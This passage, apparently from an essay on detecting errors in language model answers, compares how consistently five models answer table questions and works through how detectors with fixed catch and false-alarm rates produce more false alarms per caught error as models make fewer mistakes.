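| Model | Always right | Sometimes right | Always wrong, answers vary | Always wrong, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 40 | 36 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 67 | 17 | 1 |
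| Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 43 | 15 | 2 |
| TableLlama | 79 | 17 | 1 | 3 |

A reviewer who checked every cell with varying answers would check 23% of Gemma 2 9B's cells and end with 90% of all cells correct. The other 10% would stay wrong because the model repeats the same wrong answer, so the reviewer wouldn't check them. Bono and colleagues call the share of such errors modest, which is true as a share of all cells. But among the cells a model always gets wrong, these errors make up 6% to 14% for the three weaker models, 53% for Gemma 2 9B and 75% for TableLlama. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but it would make sense if a good model's remaining errors were disproportionately consistent ones.

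Token probabilities could in principle still flag some of these consistent errors, but a score trained to predict the spread of ten answers is not trained to flag them.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Even a detector that works equally well on every model becomes less useful as errors become rarer. Suppose it catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.83, which is as high as most single-pass scores get on trivia. Over 1,000 answers, the results would be as follows.

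| Errors | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 100 | 78% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 70 | 180 | 28% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 14 | 196 | 7% | 14 |

The first row resembles a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where the detector looks excellent. The last resembles a strong model on routine questions, where a reviewer would find nothing wrong in 196 of the 210 flagged answers. The AUROC is the same in all three rows because it doesn't depend on the error rate.

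If a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones, a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 3.5 (0.7/0.2), whatever the error rate. With 100 errors in 1,000 answers, a flag raises those odds from 1:9 to 3.5:9, a 28% chance of error. With 20 errors, it raises them from 1:49 to 3.5:49, a chance of about 7%. So as models improve, a detector with the same rates produces more false alarms for each error it catches.

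A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the flags correct, but it catches fewer errors. With 20 errors and the same bell curves, if the threshold is raised until 28% of the flags are right again, the detector catches only about 3 of the 20. The error rate also depends on what people ask, and a model that rarely fails on routine questions may fail often on obscure ones. A threshold therefore needs checking against the questions a system actually receives, just as a recalibration fitted to one domain may fail in another.

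Whether 14 false alarms per error are too many depends on what the system does with flagged answers. Withholding all 210 would lower the error rate among the rest from 2% to 0.8%, but it would discard 196 correct answers to stop 14 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 14 times as much harm as a missing correct one. If each flag instead triggers a search or a call to a stronger model, the system makes 210 extra searches or calls per 1,000 questions, which may be reasonable for another chance to correct 14 errors.
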